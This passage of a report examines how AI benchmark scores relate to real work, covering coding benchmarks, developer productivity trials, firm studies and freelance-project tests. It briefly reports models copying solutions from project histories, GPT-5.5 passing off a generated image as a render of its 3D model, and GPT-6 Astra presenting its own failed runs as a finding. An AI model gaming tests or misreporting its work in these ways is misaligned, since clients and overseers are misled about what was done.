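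Models do much better when people can correct their work. *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a Rochester Institute of Technology study of 25,264 pull requests by coding agents from May to July 2025. Projects merged about 81% of them. In most cases, a single developer reviewed the agent's code, edited it and merged it. The 81% therefore partly reflects human work, and nobody reviewed the patches blind.

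### Flawed tests and memorised answers

OpenAI's audit covered 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4%, or 82 problems. Since OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, that share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more flawed problems among those OpenAI didn't audit. In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated an overall error rate of 5 to 10%. Epoch AI, which published that estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

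The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. One task concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem report never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, including the SymPy task, the tests check for things the report didn't ask for. The developer's SymPy pull request fixed three bugs and its tests cover all three, but the model is given only the report about the missing zero. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

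OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its auditors had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a new option called `edit_only` that the problem description didn't specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this option around version 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the exact lines that one fix had changed and quoted the programmer's comment above them word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of another task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and OpenAI reviewed its published examples by hand.

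This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added to its score. The 31 nearly impossible problems make up 6% of the benchmark, so they would account for about 6 points of GPT-5.2's score if it solved them all from memory.

Flawed tests lower scores by rejecting correct fixes, while contamination raises them. The two errors don't simply cancel out, because a memorised answer helps most on the tasks with unfair tests. Suppose two equally skilled models each solve 400 fair tasks out of 500, and another 82 tasks require a name that nobody could guess. If one model saw 30 of those names in training, it scores 86% and the other scores 80%. Near the top of the scale, where developers were competing over a few points, such a lead is little evidence of greater skill.

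Contamination is a much less plausible explanation for the whole rise from 23% to 80.9%. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* tested agents on 65 changes made by the data company's engineers, almost all from a private codebase mainly in Java and C++. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, solved 62 at least once in three attempts. Snowflake was testing its own coding agent against competitors, and an attempt again counted as a success if it passed hidden tests. The result still suggests that models can fix unfamiliar code, but it doesn't show whether Snowflake's engineers would have merged the patches.

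OpenAI's audit also gives reason to question METR's assumption that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. METR based this assumption partly on 27 tasks where maintainers had reviewed failed patches and found a good patch for only one task. If the tests reject good patches more often than that, METR's merge rates are too low and the gap it reports is too wide. The two findings are hard to reconcile, although they measure different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct fix, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, and a patch that fails an unfair test may still be bad. METR's sample of failed patches was small and not random, so OpenAI's audit is better evidence of the quality of the tests.

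### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues had introduced the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). It has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, and some of the problems would take a professional hours or days. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro (Public Dataset)*, its creators tried to limit contamination by using private code from startups and public code under strict "copyleft" licences, which they expected AI developers to avoid in training. The best model at launch, GPT-5, scored 23.3%. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

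OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, which was that 200 tasks (27.4%) were broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

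Besides strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions, the auditors found tests that check too little, which can raise scores by letting an unfinished fix pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. If 27.4% to 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score between 66% and 73%. At least 8 to 14 points of the top score of 80.3% must therefore have come from tasks the auditors consider broken.

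*SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Despite the title, this is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting later history and cutting off network access.

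### Newer models and merged code

By October 2026, nobody appeared to have repeated METR's maintainer study with models released that year, which is a serious gap in the evidence. *Are LLMs not getting better?* includes the objection that METR's sample ends just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many users noticed a jump in quality.

The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks based on their own projects and set out what they would require before merging a solution. Tests and AI graders apply these criteria, and a solution that misses an essential one gets zero. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

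One task asks for a new function to print warnings throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. A later change to the function would therefore affect only the first line, which the maintainer had made a reason for rejection. Ordinary tests of the output would not catch the problem, because the output was correct.

FrontierCode shows that models from 2026 could still fall short of maintainers' written standards, but it can't show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed. Its tasks were chosen to be difficult, no maintainer reviewed the patches blind alongside human-written ones, and Cognition sells a product in this market. Epoch AI labels the later version "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*.

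*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Davis, 2026) compared 1,130 pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, all meant to improve the performance of real software projects and collected through June 2026. Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's. The difference is in the same direction as METR's, but the two groups didn't work on identical tasks, so it can't be attributed to code quality alone.

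Merging is only a proxy for good software. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. The agent that wrote the original code also wrote 69.6% of the fixes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured the effect of 30 merged patches that agents wrote to fix performance problems. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

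## Coding agents: more code and the amount of software shipped

A patch that a maintainer accepts may have taken longer to produce with an agent than by hand, may wait months to reach users, or may add something nobody needed. Researchers have therefore studied developers and whole firms at work to see how much coding agents help. They call the benefit uplift, meaning how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it.

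### METR's trials with working developers

In early randomized trials, developers using AI coding tools finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In early 2025, METR ran a trial closer to ordinary work, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

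With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A model could therefore fix most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and still be of little help to people who knew their own code well.

The models in that trial are out of date, and 16 people are too few to be strong evidence about developers in general. A LessWrong reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that the effect would vary between repeated trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat could plausibly find that developers using AI take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, although a slowdown remains more likely than not.

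METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools and recruiting 47 new developers alongside 10 of the original ones. The trial covered more than 800 tasks from 143 projects and again randomized when developers could use AI. METR reported the results in February 2026.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
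| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the figures understate the benefit, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to join a trial that would forbid it on half their tasks. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

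Leaving out tasks of this kind can change the average a lot. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. If AI saves half an hour on each of six tasks and five hours on each of the other four, it saves 23 of the 100 hours, or 23%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 5%.

METR had also cut the trial's pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more developers from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

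METR's argument about missing tasks depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will speed up, but developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect even on work they had just done. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) uses METR's data to estimate a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developers' predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, though TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no margins of error.

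TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimate to 20%. These assumptions deliberately favour a large speed-up, but they can't account for missing tasks unlike any in the sample, such as those that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2. A modest average gain fits the trial best, though the heaviest users could still be gaining much more.

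### Self-reports and a fixed task

People give much higher figures when asked how much AI helps them. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR sees reasons to doubt the size of this result. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated their own productivity gain at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

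Some of the difference may come from what people are measuring. METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build a chart of website traffic in one hour instead of the 30 it would have taken by hand. The agent made this task 30 times faster, but the developer would never have spent 30 hours on the chart. If the chart is worth about as much as an hour of ordinary work, the developer has gained nothing.

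METR's research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that gave everyone the same task, which avoids the problem of people choosing their own. The task was to speed up a script for fine-tuning (giving an existing AI model further training). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active work. People using Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

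Everyone in the pilot used AI. This made it easier to run, since no participant had to give up AI, but it means the pilot compares one model with another and doesn't show how much either helps. Like a benchmark, the task was self-contained and had a single number to improve. Nobody had to agree on what to build or review the result before customers used it. The pilot is therefore better evidence that newer models speed up such work than that a firm using them would ship more software.

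### Finished work at 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) follow code from when it is written to when the task is finished. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software shows firms what their engineering teams are doing. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton use staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change at a firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not adopted AI. If output rose by 25% at the adopting firms and by 10% at the others, the estimated effect of AI would be 15 percentage points. This works only if both groups would have changed alike without AI. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because legal checks, security approval and small pilots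 take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. A firm that bought agents because it was about to launch a big product would still distort the result.

Coding agents differ from assistants, which only suggest code while a person types. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request usually contains one or more commits.

| Outcome | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
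|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Issues completed | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant), at most 12% |

An issue here is a task in Jira, a program teams use to plan and track work. It counts as completed once its code is running in the live product, so it is much closer to what customers get than a pull request is. Completed epics, which are whole features or projects, didn't rise significantly either.

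These results rule out a gain in output above 12%, but a gain of 5% or 10% is still possible. If the other estimates are right, the gain in completed issues was at most 40% of the gain in lines of code, and at most about half of the gain in pull requests. The estimates for code include engineers who didn't use the tools their firm had bought, so they are probably lower than the effect on a typical user. That should dilute the effect on issues as well, so it doesn't explain the gap.

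A firm might also complete the same number of issues but make each one bigger. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no change in the average predicted time. Or a firm might finish the same amount of work with fewer engineers. They found no significant change in employment and can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. Their estimate for engineers is less precise, and they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so some firms could have taken part of the gain by employing fewer engineers.

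The data show that work slowed down at code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This fits METR's finding that maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests.

### Why faster writing can add so little

A hypothetical example shows how bottlenecks can limit the gain from faster coding. Suppose a software change takes ten days: three for writing, two for review, and five for everything else, such as planning, testing and waiting for a release date. If an agent halves the writing time but reviewers need 50% more time because the code is unfamiliar, the change still takes nine and a half days.

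| Stage | Before | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 3 days | 1.5 days |
| Review | 2 days | 3 days |
| Everything else | 5 days | 5 days |
| Total | 10 days | 9.5 days |

Although the developer writes the code twice as fast, the customer gets the change only 5% sooner. If review took 75% longer, the customer would get it no sooner. Even an agent that wrote the code instantly would save only 30% of the total time if review took as long as before, or 20% with the slower reviews.

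A developer can start on the next change while the last one waits for review, so the number of finished changes can rise by much more than 5% if reviewers keep up. But if a team's reviewers could handle 20 changes a week and each review now takes 50% longer, they can handle only 13. Unless they spend more time on reviews, the team will finish fewer changes than before, however many its agents write.

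### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the losses stage by stage. They studied more than 100,000 developers, using public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and internal data from Microsoft. The data cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work alone until a task is done.

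For each developer who adopted a tool, Demirer and colleagues found one with similar activity in the same calendar week a year earlier. They didn't use current non-users because many of them may be using AI in ways the data doesn't show. Developers may adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which would make any tool look good. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI.

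The table gives the combined effect of all three generations, together with the pass-through that these rounded figures imply.

| Stage | Increase | Pass-through from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,630% | n/a |
| Files changed | 290% | 18% |
| Commits | 180% | 62% |
| Pull requests | 150% | 83% |
| Projects worked on | 50% | 33% |
| Releases | 30% | 60% |

Lines of code are a poor baseline for judging how much coding agents increase the amount of software shipped, since an agent can write a hundred lines where ten would do. The gain in releases is about a sixth of the gain in commits. That fraction may somewhat understate the gain in useful output, because using an agent to improve a single project doesn't add to the number of projects, and a release may contain more new features than it used to.

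To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues treat software as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor $A$ and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by the factor

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly the stage depends on what it receives, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, is how easily that input can substitute for human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which is low and gives $\rho = -3$. With an illustrative $\theta$ of 0.5, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26%. If $\sigma$ were 1, doubling the code would raise output by 41%, and output would have no upper limit.

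The model also implies that a tool helps more when it is used later in the development process, because fewer remaining stages can weaken its effect. A modest improvement in reviewing code could therefore add more releases than a large improvement in writing it.

Demirer and colleagues looked at new software on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. From mid-2025, new apps increased sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores, more mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. This could be because the extra apps are worse or because people need time to find them, but the data don't show which.

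App stores leave out the software that firms write for themselves or sell to other firms, which makes up much of Chen and Stratton's data. The two studies use different data and measures of output, but in both, most of the extra code does not become extra finished software. Neither study could assign AI tools at random, and both end before the release of models such as Claude Fable 5.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

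In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer each month. A study by He et al., which does not name the company, followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so He et al. suggest reading its results as an upper bound.

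Little changed when the officer announced the target, but the company reached it in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing with use, doubling after roughly nine months. When He and colleagues strictly controlled for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the increase was about 50%. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

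A target like this is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, since anyone can split one pull request into two. He and colleagues found that the pull requests had instead grown larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The engineers seem to have produced more code that the company wanted, rather than just gaming the count.

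The extra work fell on reviewers, each of whom had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved code without comment. Yet the company didn't have to undo or repair merged code more often than before. In open-source projects, by contrast, Barnett found that agents' merged code was more likely than people's to need a later fix. Many of the company's old reviews may have added little. Fast approval could also let through weak designs that cause trouble only after a year or two, too late to appear in the study's data.

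The doubling in merged pull requests conflicts less with the other studies than it first seems to, because merging comes before the stages where Demirer and colleagues found some of the largest losses. Merged pull requests are described by He and colleagues as only a proxy for productivity, and their results don't establish whether customers got twice as many improvements.

### Time to reorganise

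A common reply to such findings is that firms have not had time to change how they work. Research cited by He and colleagues found that firms that invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s became more productive only when they also reorganised their work, built new skills and decentralised decisions. Agents that edit code across a whole project began to spread only in early 2025, and Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, so few of the firms in their data can have used such agents for much more than a year.

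The anonymous company gives this reply some support. A study of the company that ended a month after its developers first used AI would have found a gain of about 12% and missed most of the later increase. The company also handed much of its review work to machines. The formula that Demirer and colleagues use holds human effort at later stages fixed, but a reorganisation would change that effort.

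But time alone may not be enough. At the same company, AI brought hardly any gain in old codebases but much more in those created since 2022. Established firms often have a lot of old code. Reorganising a firm also wouldn't give people more time to try new apps.

Researchers could test whether firms need time to adjust by continuing to follow firms like those Chen and Stratton studied and comparing their completed issues by the number of months since adoption. If firms do need time, the gap between pull requests and completed issues should narrow. Better models could narrow it too, so researchers would have to compare firms in the same month, when all of them can buy the same models but some have had two years to adjust and others only a few months. Even then, early adopters may have a smaller gap simply because they are better run.

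A randomized trial would avoid that problem. A large company could give all its teams the same agents, but give a randomly chosen half of the teams more reviewers or better automated review. Over the following year, it would count the features customers use and the faults that appear. If the teams with more review capacity shipped more without extra faults, review was a bottleneck the company could remove. If they didn't, the limit would probably be somewhere else, perhaps in deciding what to build.

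## Freelance projects: office-task scores and work a client would accept

A program can test software by running it, but for most office and freelance work someone has to judge whether the report, logo or floor plan is good enough. In autumn 2025, two benchmarks of such work had very different results. The best models nearly matched human experts on OpenAI's GDPval, but the best agent did acceptable work on only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, which the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety created with the data company Scale AI.

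### Two tests of paid work

In GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released on 25 September 2025, a model produces a single piece of work for a task from a particular profession, and graders compare it with an expert's. The prompt contains all the information the model needs. According to Under30CEO, the research firm SemiAnalysis considers this unrealistic because gathering such information is a large part of real jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) summarises GDPval's first results as near human parity on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration.

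For the Index, Mazeika and colleagues collected whole projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork. They kept 240, including 3D models, building plans, videos, sound effects and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours, which raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

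At launch, the agent Manus passed six projects (2.5%), Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed five (2.1%), and GPT-5 passed four (1.7%). These differences are so small that the order of the agents means little. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. Agents delivered empty or corrupt files in 17.6% of cases and incomplete work in 35.7%, including an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

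The Index was much harder than GDPval, more likely because of the kind of work than because of missing context. Neither test required agents to find out what the client wanted. For the Index, the freelancer who had done each job supplied the brief and files, and the researchers checked that they were complete. Even on the Index, agents did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts, but they did badly at architecture and game development, where they would have had to look at their own work and notice what was wrong. Both results can therefore be correct, and neither is an estimate of how much office work AI can do.

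### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

Scores on the Index then rose quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* showed the same figure. The highest score reported so far is 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an account of the 10 November leaderboard by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

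| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | Budget per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 of 240 | Up to $30 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 of 240 | Up to $150 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 of 240 | Not reported |

The test setup changed along with the models. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard's launch version, describes a $30 spending limit and a choice between a command-line program and a simulated desktop. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The models worked in their developers' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on a computer with over 30 professional programs, and had up to 24 hours for each project. The Center also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would. The first agent kept revising until the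 second agent approved the work or the money ran out.

The July results don't include an older model in the new set-up, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the models. One comparison within the results suggests that the model matters a lot. Claude Opus 4.8 used the same software as Fable 5 and scored 8.3%, about half of Fable 5's score. Fable 5's budget limit was three times as high, but the Center chose both limits so that few projects would reach them.

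The latest jump is harder to interpret. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% (99 successes out of 240), 23 points more than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and nearly twice the 21.3% scored by the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5. Chance can't explain that lead, since the margin of error on Fable 5.2's score is about six points either way. But Welingelichte Kringen mentions only the 24-hour limit and an unspecified budget, so the set-up may have changed again.

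Contamination is unlikely to explain much of the rise either, because only 10 of the 240 projects are public. Scale Labs says it uses only the 230 private projects for official scores, but the published percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, not 230, which suggests that the public ones count too. Even if an agent had passed all ten just because it had seen them before, that would add only about four percentage points.

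The Center says the score is doubling every three months, which fits a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year. It can double only once more, because the maximum is 100%. The Center also says that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people, which Welingelichte Kringen rightly calls a prediction and not a measurement.

The 2.5% figure fairly described the agents available in October 2025 but was a poor guide to what agents could do a year later. The launch data already showed a sign of progress. When evaluators compared two agents' work directly, newer models generally did better, even though almost none of the work was acceptable, so a pass rate near zero can hide a lot of improvement. METR's maintainer study calls for the same caution because it also used models from 2025 or earlier.

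The Index also shows a limit of METR's time horizons, which make sense only if a model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Index. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

### When an AI does the grading

Three evaluators judged each project, each taking 11.4 minutes on average. To see whether AI could replace them, the Center built a grader that opens both versions of the work in the right programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted the grader's threshold until it passed about the same share of four earlier models' work as the evaluators had, roughly 3%, and then tried it on two newer models.

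Human graders passed 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, but the AI grader passed 17.9%, nearly three times as many. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 8.3% and 18.8%. The AI grader ranked the models in roughly the same order as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. Such a grader can help a developer see which of two models is better, but it can greatly overstate how much of a firm's work an agent could take over.

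One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI grader can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not rendered from it. To catch the mismatch, a grader has to open the 3D file and inspect the room, but current AI models are weak at operating 3D software. The Center concludes that an AI grader shares the limitations of the agents it grades.

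The critic may have made the problem worse, although the Center didn't test this. An agent that revises its work until another AI approves it may learn what an AI will accept without getting much closer to what a client wants, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

Human experts grading a sample of GDPval's tasks agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them about five percentage points less often. The Index's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time at launch, but this shows little about their reliability, because two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects and rejected the rest would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

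### Partial credit and full acceptance

On many tests of office work, graders use a rubric, a list of requirements that a good answer should meet, and a model gets credit for each one. A client usually needs all the important ones. If a job has $n$ requirements and a model meets each with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it meets all of them is

$$P(\text{all met}) = p^n.$$

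With 20 requirements, a model that meets each one 95% of the time meets all of them only 36% of the time.

| Requirements met on average | Jobs with all 20 met |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A small rise in the average, from 90% to 95%, triples the number of finished jobs. The acceptance rate can therefore stay near zero for a long time while partial scores rise, then increase quickly. This may partly explain what happened on the Index.

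In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same jobs, so models complete more jobs than the formula predicts. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4% on average and fully passed 45.9% of tasks. If mistakes were independent, the pass rate would have been only 28% even with five requirements per task. The actual pass rate is still more than 30 points below the average score.

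The gap is wider on AA-Briefcase, a 2026 benchmark from Artificial Analysis. Its 91 tasks come from projects that would last several weeks, with information scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. At launch, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 tasks, every model met less than half of the requirements.

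Weaker models missed whole files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. Such errors are harder to spot, so the Index's automation rate may be too high. An evaluator who spends 11 minutes on work that took a professional 29 hours could easily miss one.

SemiAnalysis released GDPx on 2 November 2026 to test models on work where they have to find the context themselves. Its tasks cover eleven fields, and agents usually have eight hours for each. In one task, a model works on a mock deal for a fund to buy most of a snack company for $880 million, and has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO reports that the best model passed 12% overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity,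 so the results partly reflect what developers block. GDPx tasks also differ from GDPval tasks in length and difficulty, so the low scores don't show how much the missing context alone matters.

### Epoch's own office work

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). Yet Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

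One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of a job was done. While running a small experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who trusted the rest of the report would have drawn a false conclusion about those models.

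Unfinished work can still be useful, but someone has to find and fix the mistakes. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write. If an AI draft takes three hours to check and five to repair, it saves only two hours, however quickly the AI produced it. A model's value can jump once its drafts are reliable enough to need only a quick look, because they then save much more time. Slow reviews limited the benefit of coding agents in a similar way.

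Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch has already partly automated that step and removed it from the test. This makes the test a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work AI can do. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do well, models will always fail the ones that remain, even as staff hand over more work to AI.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in a later round, including Fable 5.2, and that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Fable 5.2 had passed 41.3% of the projects on the Index. Doing well on self-contained freelance jobs therefore doesn't mean that a model can do the work of a particular office, where much depends on the organisation's own style and judgement.

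### What the Index leaves out

The Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, such as local photography, and jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Welingelichte Kringen adds that no assignments last months. The 41.3% is therefore a share of these projects, not of all remote work. The missing kinds of work are probably harder for an agent to do alone.

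The Index may be too strict in one respect. Agents have to match a professional's work, which counts as correct by definition. A second freelancer might not always match it either, just as some human patches failed METR's maintainer review. If human freelancers would pass 80% of the Index's projects, for example, an agent that passed 41.3% would have about half the human pass rate.

No client hired any of these agents, so the Index can't show whether businesses would give them the work. Evidence from the freelance market is still limited. *Work at the Frontier*, a study OpenAI published with Upwork in November 2026, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings. In the Netherlands, the number of self-employed people fell by 62,000 in a year to 1.2 million, but Welingelichte Kringen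 attributes this mainly to stricter checks on false self-employment. The national statistics office does not say whether AI played any part.

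## Medicine: exam scores, patients' decisions and hospital alarms

MedQA, the most widely used benchmark of medical knowledge, takes its multiple-choice questions from licensing exams for doctors. The pass mark is about 60%, and language models now score close to 100% on such exams. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache has to decide what to tell it, work out which of its suggestions fits, and then choose whether to rest, see a doctor or call an ambulance.

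### Ten scenarios, with and without a chatbot

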